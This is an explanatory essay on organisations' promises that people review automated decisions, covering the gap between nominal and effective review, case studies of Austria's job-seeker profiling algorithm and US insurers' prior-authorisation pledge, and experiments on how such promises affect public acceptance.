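# Promises of human review and the public acceptance of automated decisions

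## What a promise of human review is, and how it can be false

Public agencies and companies use software to sort applications, score risks and decide claims, and they often tell the public that a person checks the result or has the last word. Such a statement is a promise of human review. For example, a housing office might refuse someone help with the rent and, when asked why, reply that an official made the decision. The applicant will probably take this to mean that somebody opened the file, considered the circumstances and could have decided otherwise. But software may have produced the refusal, and the official may only have released it along with several hundred others, and the applicant could not tell the difference from outside.

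The difference can decide the outcome of a case. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) retells an anecdote from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, but it shows what people hope a reviewer will do.

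The usual term for such a person is a human in the loop. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define it as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". They distinguish this from a human on the loop, who oversees the whole process, and from off-the-loop systems, which have no human involvement. They call their own definition problematic because it leaves out the many other ways people affect an algorithmic system. The narrow sense is still useful for a promise made to an applicant, who cares about one file. A human in the loop is therefore a person who can influence or overturn the outcome of a particular case that a machine has sorted or decided. This excludes the programmers who built the system and a manager who reads the monthly error statistics.

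In effective review, a person has the information, time, skill and authority to change an outcome, and does so when the outcome is wrong. Nominal review officially takes place but has little or no influence on outcomes. The review gap is the difference between the review an organisation promises and the review it carries out.

Official bodies now make much the same distinction. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). The EDPS takes four conditions for this from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the system must give the reviewer a means to intervene, and the reviewer must have the relevant information, be free to override, and want to do the job properly (which the researchers call "fitting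 intentions"). In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights likewise concluded that the mere presence of a human is not enough. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have.

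### The appearance of a reviewer

An applicant sees only a letter or a clerk and has to guess how the decision was made. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) therefore distinguish between whether a human is in the loop of a system that decides cases and whether a human appears to be. They name each of the four possible combinations.

| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
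|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging software | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk delivers a decision that the clerk has no power to change |
| **No human appears to be in the loop** | Faux automation: hired workers type in receipts that users think software is reading | Full automation: a lottery allocates a benefit or a burden |

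In manifest humanity and full automation, a system is what it appears to be. In faux automation, people secretly do work that appears to be automated. The receipts in the table are an example. They belonged to users of Expensify, an app for expense reports, who learned in 2017 that workers hired online were reading and transcribing the handwritten ones.

A false promise of human review belongs in the opposite corner. The word "skeuomorphic" comes from design, where a skeuomorph is a feature that once did a job and survives as ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. Sometimes the ornament is a machine that sounds like a person. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a telephone assistant that booked a haircut in a voice full of pauses and "mm-hmm"s, and the person who answered got no warning that a machine was calling. (Google later admitted that humans started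 about a quarter of Duplex calls, so the product was also a case of faux automation.)

A living person can also give a false appearance of human review. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who tells a driver that registering a car requires a paper insurance card, not a digital one. The driver sees a human face and supposes that a good enough argument might work, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception. The test is influence over the particular case, so the clerk belongs in the same category as a talking machine. The clerk is in effect part of the system's interface, since every driver would leave with the same result if the office replaced the clerk with a screen showing the rule.

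The test is easy to meet. An official who can move a file up the queue, or get it more attention from the institution, counts as in the loop even if they cannot grant anything. A system can therefore qualify as manifest humanity and still fall well short of effective review.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also concede, in a footnote, that their table simplifies both questions. Humans may have more or less discretion. Appearance also varies by degree, since people may know that somebody is involved but misjudge what that person does, and some users may understand a system better than others. This matters for promises of review because a promise can mislead even when it is partly true. The housing office may well employ an official who clicks on every refusal, in which case the applicant is mistaken about how much the click matters.

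### Five ways a promise can be false

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, coined the name "quasi-automation" for systems in which people rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. Wagner proposed seven signs of it: too little time, poor qualifications, heavy personal liability, little support, work that forces the operator to adapt to the machine, missing information and missing authority. For an applicant, the promise of human review can be false in five ways: no reviewer exists, the reviewer sees only some of the cases, or the reviewer lacks the time, the information or the authority to correct a wrong decision.

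An employer can tell candidates in good faith that people make its hiring decisions when no one is meaningfully involved in them. *Recruitment rewired*, a report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions, the legal term for decisions without meaningful human involvement. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decision-making, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026).

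A false promise of human review is harder to spot when real people review some of the cases. Wagner describes how Facebook handled complaints about posts in the late 2010s. An algorithm decided which posts reached a moderator, based on how many users had complained, how urgent the complaint seemed and whether the media had picked up the story. Dozens of users reportedly had to complain before anyone looked, though Wagner's evidence for this is anecdotal. Sampling creates a milder version of the same problem. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that organisations analyse a fixed share of their decision logs, for example 10 per cent. That is a sensible way to find faults in a system, but a 10 per cent sample leaves out nine in ten decisions, and applicants may wrongly assume that the audit covered theirs.

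Even when a person reviews every case, they may have too little time to do it properly. Frontex, the EU's border agency, put the average time a border guard has to judge a traveller at 12 seconds. Wagner infers that guards would hardly get longer to consider a computer's warning. This is only an inference, but reports on content moderators support it. Low-paid workers in the Philippines dealt with thousands of items a day and had a few seconds for each. The remedies on the EDPS checklist include a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during review.

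Reviewers can lack information because they never see the relevant facts, or because they see the machine's result and cannot interpret it. In the Basque Country, police officers and later judges received scores from a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret the scores and sometimes followed the recommendation uncritically. Attaching an explanation to the result does not always help. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in short written cases. When the software gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily readable explanation, the clinicians' choices became less accurate.

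Reviewers can have formal authority to override a decision but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers had the formal right to override it. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The same advisers had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to step in, so several of the five failures can affect the same reviewer.

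Even a reviewer who has everything necessary may go along with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS also cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

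Wagner wants reviewers to change decisions regularly, and suspects that those who very rarely disagree with the machine lack real power to do so. Rare disagreement is a fair warning sign but weak proof, because the machine may seldom be wrong. Distinguishing the two cases would require counting the errors that went uncorrected.

### Acceptance, trust and perceived legitimacy

A promise of review may affect several attitudes that people do not distinguish in everyday speech. Acceptance is agreement that using an automated system for a given decision is appropriate. Trust is the expectation that the system, or the organisation behind it, will do its work competently and fairly. Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that a decision or an authority is proper and that people ought to comply with it. The National Institute of Justice's *Legitimacy and Community Cooperation With Law Enforcement*,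 a talk for the US Department of Justice, similarly uses "legitimacy" for a felt obligation to obey or defer to an authority. A person can hold one of these attitudes without holding the others. The refused applicant may think it proper for a housing office to use software, distrust the software that this office bought, and still comply with the decision because the office has the right to make it.

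Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale, has studied where legitimacy comes from. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, draws on interviews with 652 citizens who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Their view of how fair the procedure had been strongly influenced both their satisfaction with the outcome and their opinion of the authorities. On a podcast of the University of Virginia School of Law, Tyler said that anyone who wants people to accept legal authority should create procedures "that they will experience as being fair". ("Accept" here means deferring to a decision, which is closer to perceived legitimacy than to acceptance as defined above.)

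Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divides these judgements of fairness into two parts. The first is about how the authority decides, and covers neutrality and voice, the chance to tell one's side of the story. The second is about how the authority treats people, and covers trust and respect. A human reviewer could plausibly help with voice and respect, since a person can listen, but some people might prefer the machine on neutrality. Tyler's interviewees had dealt with the police or the courts themselves. *Governing Amid Diversity*, an article on the legitimacy of government, notes that nearly all such research concerned local authorities with whom the respondents had personal experience. Someone who only reads that an official checks every decision has no such experience, so the finding may not fully apply to them.

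Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that the legitimacy of a decision, especially an unwelcome one, often depends on visible signs that the procedure was regular and fair. American law sometimes protects these signs for their own sake. For example, it requires judges to withdraw from cases in which they merely appear partial. An official's name on a refusal letter is another such sign. The applicant can see the name but not how long the official spent on the file, so a false promise of review may give the decision as much legitimacy as a true one until somebody finds out. Meanwhile, the false promise leaves the applicant without a real chance to contest the decision.

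## Why agencies and companies promise human review

An organisation that automates decisions may promise human review because it believes that reviewers prevent harm. It may also want to calm critics, ease the public into a new technology, reassure buyers, stay outside the rules on solely automated decisions, or have somebody to answer for mistakes. Only preventing harm depends directly on reviewers correcting errors, and review in name only can serve the other purposes, at least until somebody investigates it. Organisations talk readily about preventing harm but seldom admit to the other motives, so the evidence for those often comes from the timing and circumstances of the promise.

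### Preventing harm

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it described human oversight, along with other measures, as "strictly necessary to mitigate the risks to fundamental rights and safety". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes this statement in a survey of 41 policy documents, most of them laws, bills and official guidance. Many of the policies let a government use an algorithm only if a person keeps some control over the decision. Canada's federal agencies, for example, must have a human make the final decision when they use a high-risk system. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition.

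Governments hope that algorithms will decide more accurately and consistently than officials, who can be biased or arbitrary. But algorithms also make mistakes, and they apply the same fixed rules to people whose circumstances the designers did not foresee. An official who checks each result could, in theory, catch the mistakes and allow for unusual circumstances.

Many lawmakers probably believe this, but Green found that they rarely cite evidence for it and appeal instead to human rights and dignity. The policies and guidance that do mention research usually express reservations, particularly about automation bias. A promise of human review can therefore be sincere even if nobody has tested whether the reviewers can do what it requires.

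Some sincere reasons for involving a person have little to do with accuracy. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues discuss a family who were upset in 2019 when a doctor appeared by video on a hospital robot's screen to tell a patient that he was dying. The family did not object to how the doctor had reached the prognosis, but they thought a person should have been in the room. An agency might likewise keep a clerk at the counter out of decency, even if the clerk has no power over the decision.

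### Calming critics and winning users

The public often resists government algorithms. Green mentions protesters who carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms", and others who chanted "Fuck the algorithm". Green argues that worries about inhuman and inflexible systems led policymakers to turn to human oversight, which looks like a responsible compromise between using algorithms freely and giving them up.

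In June 2025, Mehmet Oz named public anger as the reason for a promise, which officials rarely do. Oz heads the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency responsible for the main public health insurance programmes. Dozens of private insurers had just signed a pledge that included a commitment to medical review of denials. The killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024 had set off widespread anger about such denials, and Oz said the pledge was a direct response to public feeling. "There's violence in the streets over these issues," he said, according to KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026). In the official announcement, CMS (2025) quoted him as calling the commitments a step towards "restoring trust". Both remarks concern how the public felt about insurers, though neither rules out a real wish to improve the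 reviews.

A promise of human involvement can also ease people into a technology they have not yet used. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues expect companies and agencies to keep up the appearance of human involvement "to drive adoption", because some users feel alienated when they find no person in the process. They accept that easing the move to full automation can justify this appearance, but only in the short to medium term. Their best-known example is a story, which they warn may be apocryphal, about an American cake-mix manufacturer. In the story, sales rose after the manufacturer changed the recipe so that bakers had to add fresh eggs, which made the cake feel home-made.

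The history of lifts offers firmer evidence. Early operators brought the car level with each floor by hand and worked the doors. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, dates the driverless lift to 1900 and reports that people hated it. Lee Gray, a historian of lifts, told Henn that passengers stepped in, looked around, and walked straight back out to ask where the operator was. Building owners kept operators on for a time after lifts became more automatic. *The Same as It Was*, an article in the trade magazine Elevator World, explains that operators still had essential work to do and gave riders "a sense of security and confidence" in the advancing technology.

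For much of this period, buildings probably kept lift operators more for the essential work they did than for public confidence. Early push-button lifts suited buildings with little traffic, while the faster lifts that followed in larger buildings still relied on operators, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. In *The Evolution of Elevators*, Nichols (2018), of the lift manufacturer Otis, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, half a century later than Henn does. Whichever date is right, many operators in tall buildings did work that was not yet automated. Public confidence was also a reason, but it is hard to say how much it mattered.

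The lift industry also had to reassure riders once the operators had gone. In 1945 a strike by New York's operators kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs, and building owners demanded a change. The industry ran advertisements in which children pressed the buttons and grandmothers rode in the car. It installed a recorded voice, an emergency telephone and a large red stop button. An applicant who is promised human review cannot see the reviewer, but lift passengers could see whether an operator was at the controls, and they could see the stop button and press it themselves.

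Buyers of software want reassurance as well. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and health care. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, sets out the economic reasoning behind the requirement. Oversight should reduce the risks of AI, lower risks should build trust, and trust should encourage people and organisations to adopt AI. The opening recital lists "promoting the uptake" of trustworthy AI among the Act's purposes. For example, a hospital's managers might find diagnostic software easier to buy, and easier to defend to patients, if doctors review its recommendations. The reasoning is weakest where it assumes that oversight reduces risk. Buyers may trust a system more because a doctor signs off on its results, even if the doctor cannot tell which results are wrong.

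### The Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, had several of these motives. In October 2018 it announced an algorithm that would sort job seekers by their prospects of finding work. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the system in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, using technical papers, government documents and the AMS's answers to official inquiries.

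The algorithm was to put a person in group A if it gave them at least a 66 per cent chance of working for 90 days or more within the next seven months. Group C was for people with a 25 per cent chance or less of working for at least 180 days within two years. Everybody else would go into group B, which would receive most of the support. The AMS reasoned that expensive training did little for people who would soon find work anyway, or who would probably not find it even with training. Somebody classified wrongly could therefore miss out on a place on a course.

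The AMS promoted the system as objective and precise. It told Austria's equal treatment ombud that it aimed for "the highest objectivity possible". Synthesis, which developed the algorithm, reported that 80 to 84 per cent of the people placed in group A turned out to belong there, as did 81 to 91 per cent of those placed in group C. Defenders of the system also claimed that staff had assessed job seekers more negatively than the software did.

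Precision can make an algorithm look more accurate than it is, because it doesn't count the people wrongly left out of a group. Allhutter and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which 30 per cent belong in group A. Out of 100 people, one algorithm might place 30 in group A and be right about 24, while another might place 10 there and be right about 8. Both have a precision of 80 per cent, but the first misplaces 12 people and the second misplaces 24. Synthesis published no precision figures for group B and no counts of people wrongly left out of A or C.

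In the later study *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) applied the model to data on young job seekers in Vienna. They found that it would misclassify more than 30 per cent of them, and judged its accuracy insufficient for practical use. The model also tended to place women wrongly in the group with high chances, which would have given them less support. These results cover one age group in one city and measure something different from the published figures, so they do not directly refute those figures, but they suggest that advisers would have had many errors to catch.

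Synthesis's first paper on the AMS algorithm, in October 2018, did not explain how advisers would use the classifications. Critics then objected to the use of gender and other sensitive data, and several official bodies began asking questions. In May 2019 Synthesis published a companion paper on the system's "social compatibility", which described the algorithm's result as a "second opinion". The head of the AMS acknowledged "weaknesses of the system" and expected advisers to correct them. Advisers were supposed to consider a job seeker's motivation, soft skills and social network, which the algorithm did not measure.

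The order of events suggests that the AMS and its supplier emphasised the advisers' role to answer their critics. But they may always have intended advisers to decide and only written this down when somebody asked. There is good evidence that the AMS took the advisers' role seriously. According to a ruling by the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, the AMS instructed advisers in its guidelines to discuss the result with the job seeker and record any disagreement, and it ran courses to train them not to accept the result without question.

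Praising an algorithm's precision and calling it a second opinion are not strictly contradictory. Forecasts can be right about most people and wrong about a particular client, and an adviser may know something about that client that isn't in the data. But the adviser still has to work out which forecasts are wrong. Allhutter and colleagues doubt that advisers could have done so, since the categories were coarse and the forecasts came from patterns in many other people's records. An adviser who learned that a client's age and occupational group had lowered the score would still not know whether the score was wrong for that client.

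The two descriptions also implied different amounts of work. Austria's labour ministry expected the algorithm to bring "potential savings regarding personnel and resources". But the AMS wanted advisers to tell each client about the classification and the main factors behind it, and to give their reasons if they overruled it. That would have taken more time in consultations that were already comparatively short, and advisers could save time by accepting the classification. Synthesis itself warned that the algorithm must not become the "first opinion".

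Giving advisers the final say also made them responsible for mistakes. The AMS told the equal treatment ombud that its advisers would know they were using an "assistance system, which does not take over their responsibility". A job seeker might welcome having a person to complain to, but an adviser could take the blame for an error that began in the software.

Finally, the advisers' role helped the AMS legally. European data protection law places special limits on solely automated decisions, and Allhutter and colleagues argue that the "second opinion" label allowed the AMS to avoid these limits. They also argue that, under Austria's equal treatment law, the AMS could include attributes such as gender only because it presented the algorithm as mere support for a human decision.

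In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the system from January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but argued that the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody could check compliance with them. It also thought that advisers with less time for each consultation might routinely adopt the computer's result. In December 2020, a federal court sided with the AMS. The judges considered the guidelines clear and binding, and held that how advisers might behave in practice was separate from whether the processing itself was lawful.

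The highest administrative court overturned this judgment in 2023 and sent the case back. In September 2025 the federal court again ruled for the AMS, because advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the algorithm, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). But the AMS had already deleted the system's data in 2020, losing almost all of a roughly 2.5 million euro investment, and its head said that it would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The advisers' final say helped win the case, although they never used the system nationwide and nobody could count how often they would have overruled it.

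### What the American insurers promised

A promise of human review can be much vaguer than it sounds. The organisation's commitment depends on which cases the review covers, when it happens, who does it, what information and time they have, whether they can overturn the decision, and who checks that any of this happens. The American insurers' pledge of June 2025 is useful to examine on these points because it was short and reached a large audience.

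The pledge concerns prior authorisation, which requires patients or their doctors to get an insurer's approval before a treatment. CMS said that the pledge applied to plans covering nearly eight in ten Americans. The sixth of the insurers' six commitments deals with human review. AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, wrote in a letter to a national organisation of state legislators that participating plans affirmed that "all non-approved requests based on clinical reasons" would "continue to be reviewed by medical professionals". AHIP added that this was "a standard already in place".

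The insurers were thus promising to carry on as before, but the American Hospital Association (2025), whose members have to request many of these approvals, listed medical review among the areas it considered "particularly ripe for reform". If medical professionals were already reviewing every clinical refusal when the public became angry about refusals, a promise to continue gave patients little reason to expect change.

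The commitment covers requests that an insurer refuses for clinical reasons, for instance because it considers a scan unnecessary. It does not clearly cover refusals over a missing form, a hospital outside the insurer's network or a treatment that the policy excludes. The insurer classifies its own reasons, so it has some control over which cases need a medical reviewer. The word "requests" also suggests that the commitment applies to decisions made before treatment. Sally Nix, a patient advocate, told KFF Health News that nothing in the pledge stops an insurer from approving care and later refusing to pay for it.

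These limits were easy to miss in the shorter versions that reached the public. CMS announced that medical professionals would review "all clinical denials", which is close to AHIP's wording. But Roll Call (2025), a newspaper that covers Congress, reported that medical professionals would review "all coverage denials". A reader could reasonably conclude that a doctor would look at any refusal to pay, including one caused by a missing form.

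The wording also leaves open when the review happens. A medical professional might study the request and decide whether to refuse it, confirm a refusal proposed by software, or see the case only after the patient has learned of the refusal. All three could count as reviewing a "non-approved request", but they would affect the patient very differently, because a reviewer who starts from a proposed refusal may be inclined to agree with it, and a patient who has already received a refusal may have given up.

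"Medical professionals" is also a broad term. It could mean a specialist in the patient's illness, a doctor from an unrelated field or a nurse, and the reviewer could work for the insurer. AHIP's *Improving Prior Authorization for Patients & Providers* (2025), a report from the same month, mentions professionals "employed by health plans" who help to design prior authorisation and have expertise in fields such as cardiology, oncology or psychiatry. But the pledge does not require the same expertise of the people who review individual refusals.

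The insurers' commitment sets no minimum for the information or time a reviewer must have when considering a refusal. A reviewer could spend a few seconds on a summary of the patient's record. The insurers were more specific elsewhere in the pledge, where they promised real-time approvals for most requests by 2027 and a 90-day period in which a new insurer would honour certain approvals from the old one.

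The word "reviewed" also does not mean that the reviewer can change the result. The professional might have full authority to approve the treatment immediately, or might only be able to recommend approval to somebody else or sign the refusal. Insurers may well give their reviewers full authority, but they did not commit to it here.

Government officials gave different impressions of who would check that insurers kept the pledge. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told reporters that it would succeed where earlier ones had failed because "we have metrics, and we have deadlines, and we have oversight", as the American Hospital Association (2025) reported on the day of the announcement. Oz was more cautious at the same news conference, saying "The pledge is not a mandate," according to KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*. AHIP promised that the plans' progress would be tracked and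 reported, but its letter did not name an independent auditor. Oz also spoke of public dashboards. A year later KFF Health News found that none existed, and federal officials did not respond to its questions about how they were holding insurers to account.

In April 2026 AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association announced that insurers had removed 11 per cent of their prior authorisation requirements, which meant 6.5 million fewer authorisations (*Insurers have cut prior auth requirements by 11%*, Becker's Hospital Review). These figures measure a separate commitment to require fewer approvals, not how carefully anyone reviews the requests that insurers still refuse.

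Three industry statements to KFF Health News in 2026 differ considerably. Chris Bond, a spokesperson for AHIP, called prior authorisation "a vital patient safeguard" and said that plans were working continuously to carry out their commitments. He defended the practice in general terms but did not specify who reviews requests or which requests they review, so a patient could not use his statement to find out what had happened to a particular request.

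Betsy Adler and Justin Young, who were insured by Minnesota-based Medica, ran up more than $4,000 in out-of-network charges after their daughter was born with a serious heart defect. Adler said the company had told her that a referral was missing. Asked about the family, a Medica spokesperson declined to discuss the case for privacy reasons and said the company was committed to helping Adler understand her benefits, but did not mention a reviewer. The 2025 commitment may not have required one, because a dispute over a referral is administrative even if the patient is critically ill.

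Independent Health, an insurer in New York State, gave the most specific answer. It had approved Jocelyn Austin's admission to an inpatient centre for substance abuse but later refused to pay, and the centre billed Austin more than $12,000. The 2025 pledge does not clearly cover refusals made after treatment. A company spokesperson said that the treatment did not match what the insurer had authorised, that the medical record did not sufficiently support the bill, and that an outside consultant had reviewed and confirmed these findings. The word "confirmed" suggests that the insurer had reached its view before the consultant became involved. The spokesperson did not say whether the consultant was a clinician, read the whole medical record or could order payment.

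## What experiments show about the effect on acceptance

Agencies and companies expect a promise of human review to reassure the public. Researchers have tested this with vignettes, short descriptions of an imaginary decision. Participants might read how an office uses software to decide who gets a visa, then rate the procedure. The researchers randomly vary details, such as whether a person oversees the software, so they can attribute differences in the ratings to those details.

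In most of these experiments, people viewed the software more favorably when a person took part in the decision. But the effect was often small, and it depended on the decision and on what the person did. In a study of China's pandemic controls, the effect was reversed.

### What one sentence is worth

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, recruited 294 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person rated 30 descriptions of government software, for 8,820 ratings in all. The software decided which potholes to fix, which schools to fund, which neighbourhoods to patrol, which health services a patient would receive or who would leave prison early. Every description gave an error rate between 10 and 50 per cent, which in the parole descriptions was how often the wrong prisoner stayed in prison.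 Participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate". The slider ran from −100 to +100, but participants could not see the numbers.

Each description ended with one of three sentences, stating that the organisation "hires a privacy professional to oversee the decision", that it notifies citizens that a computer program makes the decision, or that it neither notifies citizens nor provides oversight.

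Compared with notice alone, the sentence about a professional raised the rating by 11.08 points, and the admission that the organisation did neither lowered it by 23.02 points. Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the rating by 10.80 points.

These figures can be used to express the effect of the sentence about professional oversight in percentage points of error. Suppose an agency notifies citizens that software decides, and the software is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. If the error rate rises to 30 per cent, the rating falls by 10.80 points. Replacing the notice with the sentence about a professional raises the rating by 11.08 points, enough to offset about 10 percentage points of error. Compared with a description that admits there is neither notice nor oversight, the sentence raises the rating by 34.10 points, which offsets about 32 percentage points of error. On that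 basis, people would find software that is wrong half the time but overseen by a professional about as legitimate as software that is wrong 18 per cent of the time and has neither safeguard.

The figure of 32 probably overstates the effect of a promise. No real agency would announce that it neither informs citizens nor oversees its software, and none of the descriptions left the subject out, as an ordinary letter might.

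Both calculations also assume that ratings fall by the same amount for every 10-percentage-point rise in the error rate. In fact, average ratings fell by almost 18 points when the error rate went from 10 to 20 per cent, but by only 6 when it went from 40 to 50. For a fairly accurate system, the sentence would therefore make up for only about 6 percentage points of error.

The sentence promising human review raised acceptance much more for some decisions than for others. The last column of this table divides that gain by the loss from errors for the same decision.

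| Decision | Points gained from the oversight sentence, compared with notice | Points lost for each 10 percentage points of error | Error that the sentence makes up for, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes | 2.34 | 12.07 | 2 |
| School funding | 8.68 | 10.14 | 9 |
| Health services | 12.72 | 10.26 | 12 |
| Police patrols | 16.77 | 10.53 | 16 |
| Parole | 18.98 | 11.06 | 17 |

The gain for potholes was too small to distinguish from zero. Waldman and Martin found that oversight helped most with the most important decisions, though they had expected it to help least there. An agency therefore has the most to gain from mentioning a reviewer where a wrong decision does the most harm.

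The experiment does not show that people are more forgiving of errors when a professional oversees the software. The statistical model adds the effect of the sentence about oversight to the effect of the errors, so the sentence's estimated effect is the same 11 points whether the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases or in 50. Showing that oversight softens the penalty for errors would require comparing the effect of errors with and without a professional. Waldman and Martin expected oversight to soften the penalty somewhat, but they do not report this comparison.

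It is also unclear how participants understood the oversight. They learned the error rate before they read about the professional, so some may have thought that the professional would correct those errors, while others may have thought that the errors remained despite the oversight. The sentence about the professional made participants more accepting even though it did not say that this person looked at individual cases or could overturn any of them, and a privacy expert is an odd choice to oversee parole.

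Only the descriptions with a professional received a positive average rating, a modest 8.94. A separate group of 305 people gave similar decisions made by humans without software an average rating of −8.72. The descriptions of human decisions did not mention any supervision, so the comparison does not show that people generally prefer supervised software to officials.

### Reviewers compared with accuracy and cost

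In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) tested whether human involvement makes people more tolerant of a system's other faults. They surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019 using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between two options that differ in several ways at once. Researchers then work out how much each feature influences the choice.

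Every respondent chose between systems for granting work visas and between systems for granting parking permits. The parking permits depended on where the applicant lived for some respondents, which left officials little discretion, and on need and caring responsibilities for others, which left officials a lot. In each system, an administrator processed the application and an algorithm made 100, 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the decision.

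The table shows how much a feature changed the probability that respondents chose a system, in percentage points.

| Feature | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make 75 per cent of the decision, instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| The algorithm is 99 per cent accurate, instead of 80 | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
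| An application costs the highest price shown, instead of £10 | −20 | −18 | −18 |

Human involvement clearly increased acceptance in the visa task. The evidence was weaker for parking permits with little discretion, and the one-point gain for permits with much discretion could easily be due to chance. In that last task, respondents seemed to slightly prefer systems in which humans made 25 per cent of the decision to fully automated ones, but not systems in which humans made more of it, though this evidence is also weak.

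Accuracy, price and the right to appeal mattered much more than human involvement. In the visa task, a 19-percentage-point improvement in accuracy had an effect of 18 points, while human involvement had an effect of 4 points, equivalent to about 4 percentage points of error. That is less than half the figure from the American experiment. The British respondents compared whole systems side by side and could see prices and appeal rights, which may have made them less likely to choose a system because an official was involved.

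Horvath and colleagues found no evidence that human involvement made people more tolerant of errors. In all three tasks, accuracy mattered no less when humans were heavily involved. They also found little sign that human involvement made up for secrecy, private developers or the lack of an appeal. The main exception was price, as a £100 charge for parking permits decided with little discretion put off fewer respondents when humans made most of the decision, perhaps because people expect to pay for an official's time.

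The respondents had to choose one system from each pair, even if they disliked both. A gain of 4 percentage points therefore does not mean that 4 per cent more people would find the software acceptable. When they rated the fairness of each system separately, human involvement had an even smaller effect. It raised the ratings slightly for visas and had no detectable effect for parking permits.

The experiment may nevertheless have understated the value of human involvement. Even when the algorithm made the whole decision, the description said that an administrator processed the application, so respondents never saw a system without an administrator. They may also have wondered what it means for an algorithm to make a quarter of a decision. It could mean that the administrator reconsiders every case or decides three cases in four.

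The benefit in the visa task was concentrated among people who preferred dealing with public offices in person or by telephone rather than through an app. They chose fully automated systems 47 per cent of the time and systems with 75 per cent human involvement 54 per cent of the time. People who preferred apps cared little how much the official did. A promise of human review may matter most to people who already find digital services uncomfortable.

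### Reviewing every case or only some

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) tested whether the public cares how much an official is involved in a decision, which can range from a full analysis to an occasional look. Each of their 1,598 American participants read about one way of making decisions, applied to police patrols, school admissions and the placement of refugees, and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

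In two of the procedures, an official used a computer's assessment and had the final say. In one description, the official always analysed the case independently before deciding. In the other, the official usually relied on the computer alone and analysed only some cases. The researchers compared these with a procedure in which officials worked without a computer and one in which no official could override the computer.

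| Procedure | All settings | Police patrols | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer assists, official always analyses the case | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Official decides without a computer | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Computer assists, official sometimes analyses the case | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Computer decides alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

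A guarantee that an official analyses every case raised the overall rating by 0.56 points compared with the computer alone. Having an official analyse cases only sometimes raised it by 0.20 points. People therefore responded to how much the official reviewed, at least when they were told plainly. Both gains are small on a seven-point scale, and all four procedures scored above its midpoint.

The difference between "always" and "sometimes" gives a rough idea of what an agency could gain by overstating its review. If it said that officials analysed every case when they analysed only some, it might score 5.20 instead of 4.84 for as long as people believed it. It would also avoid a lot of work. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that having an official analyse every case saves no labour, because the computer's assessment is added to the official's own.

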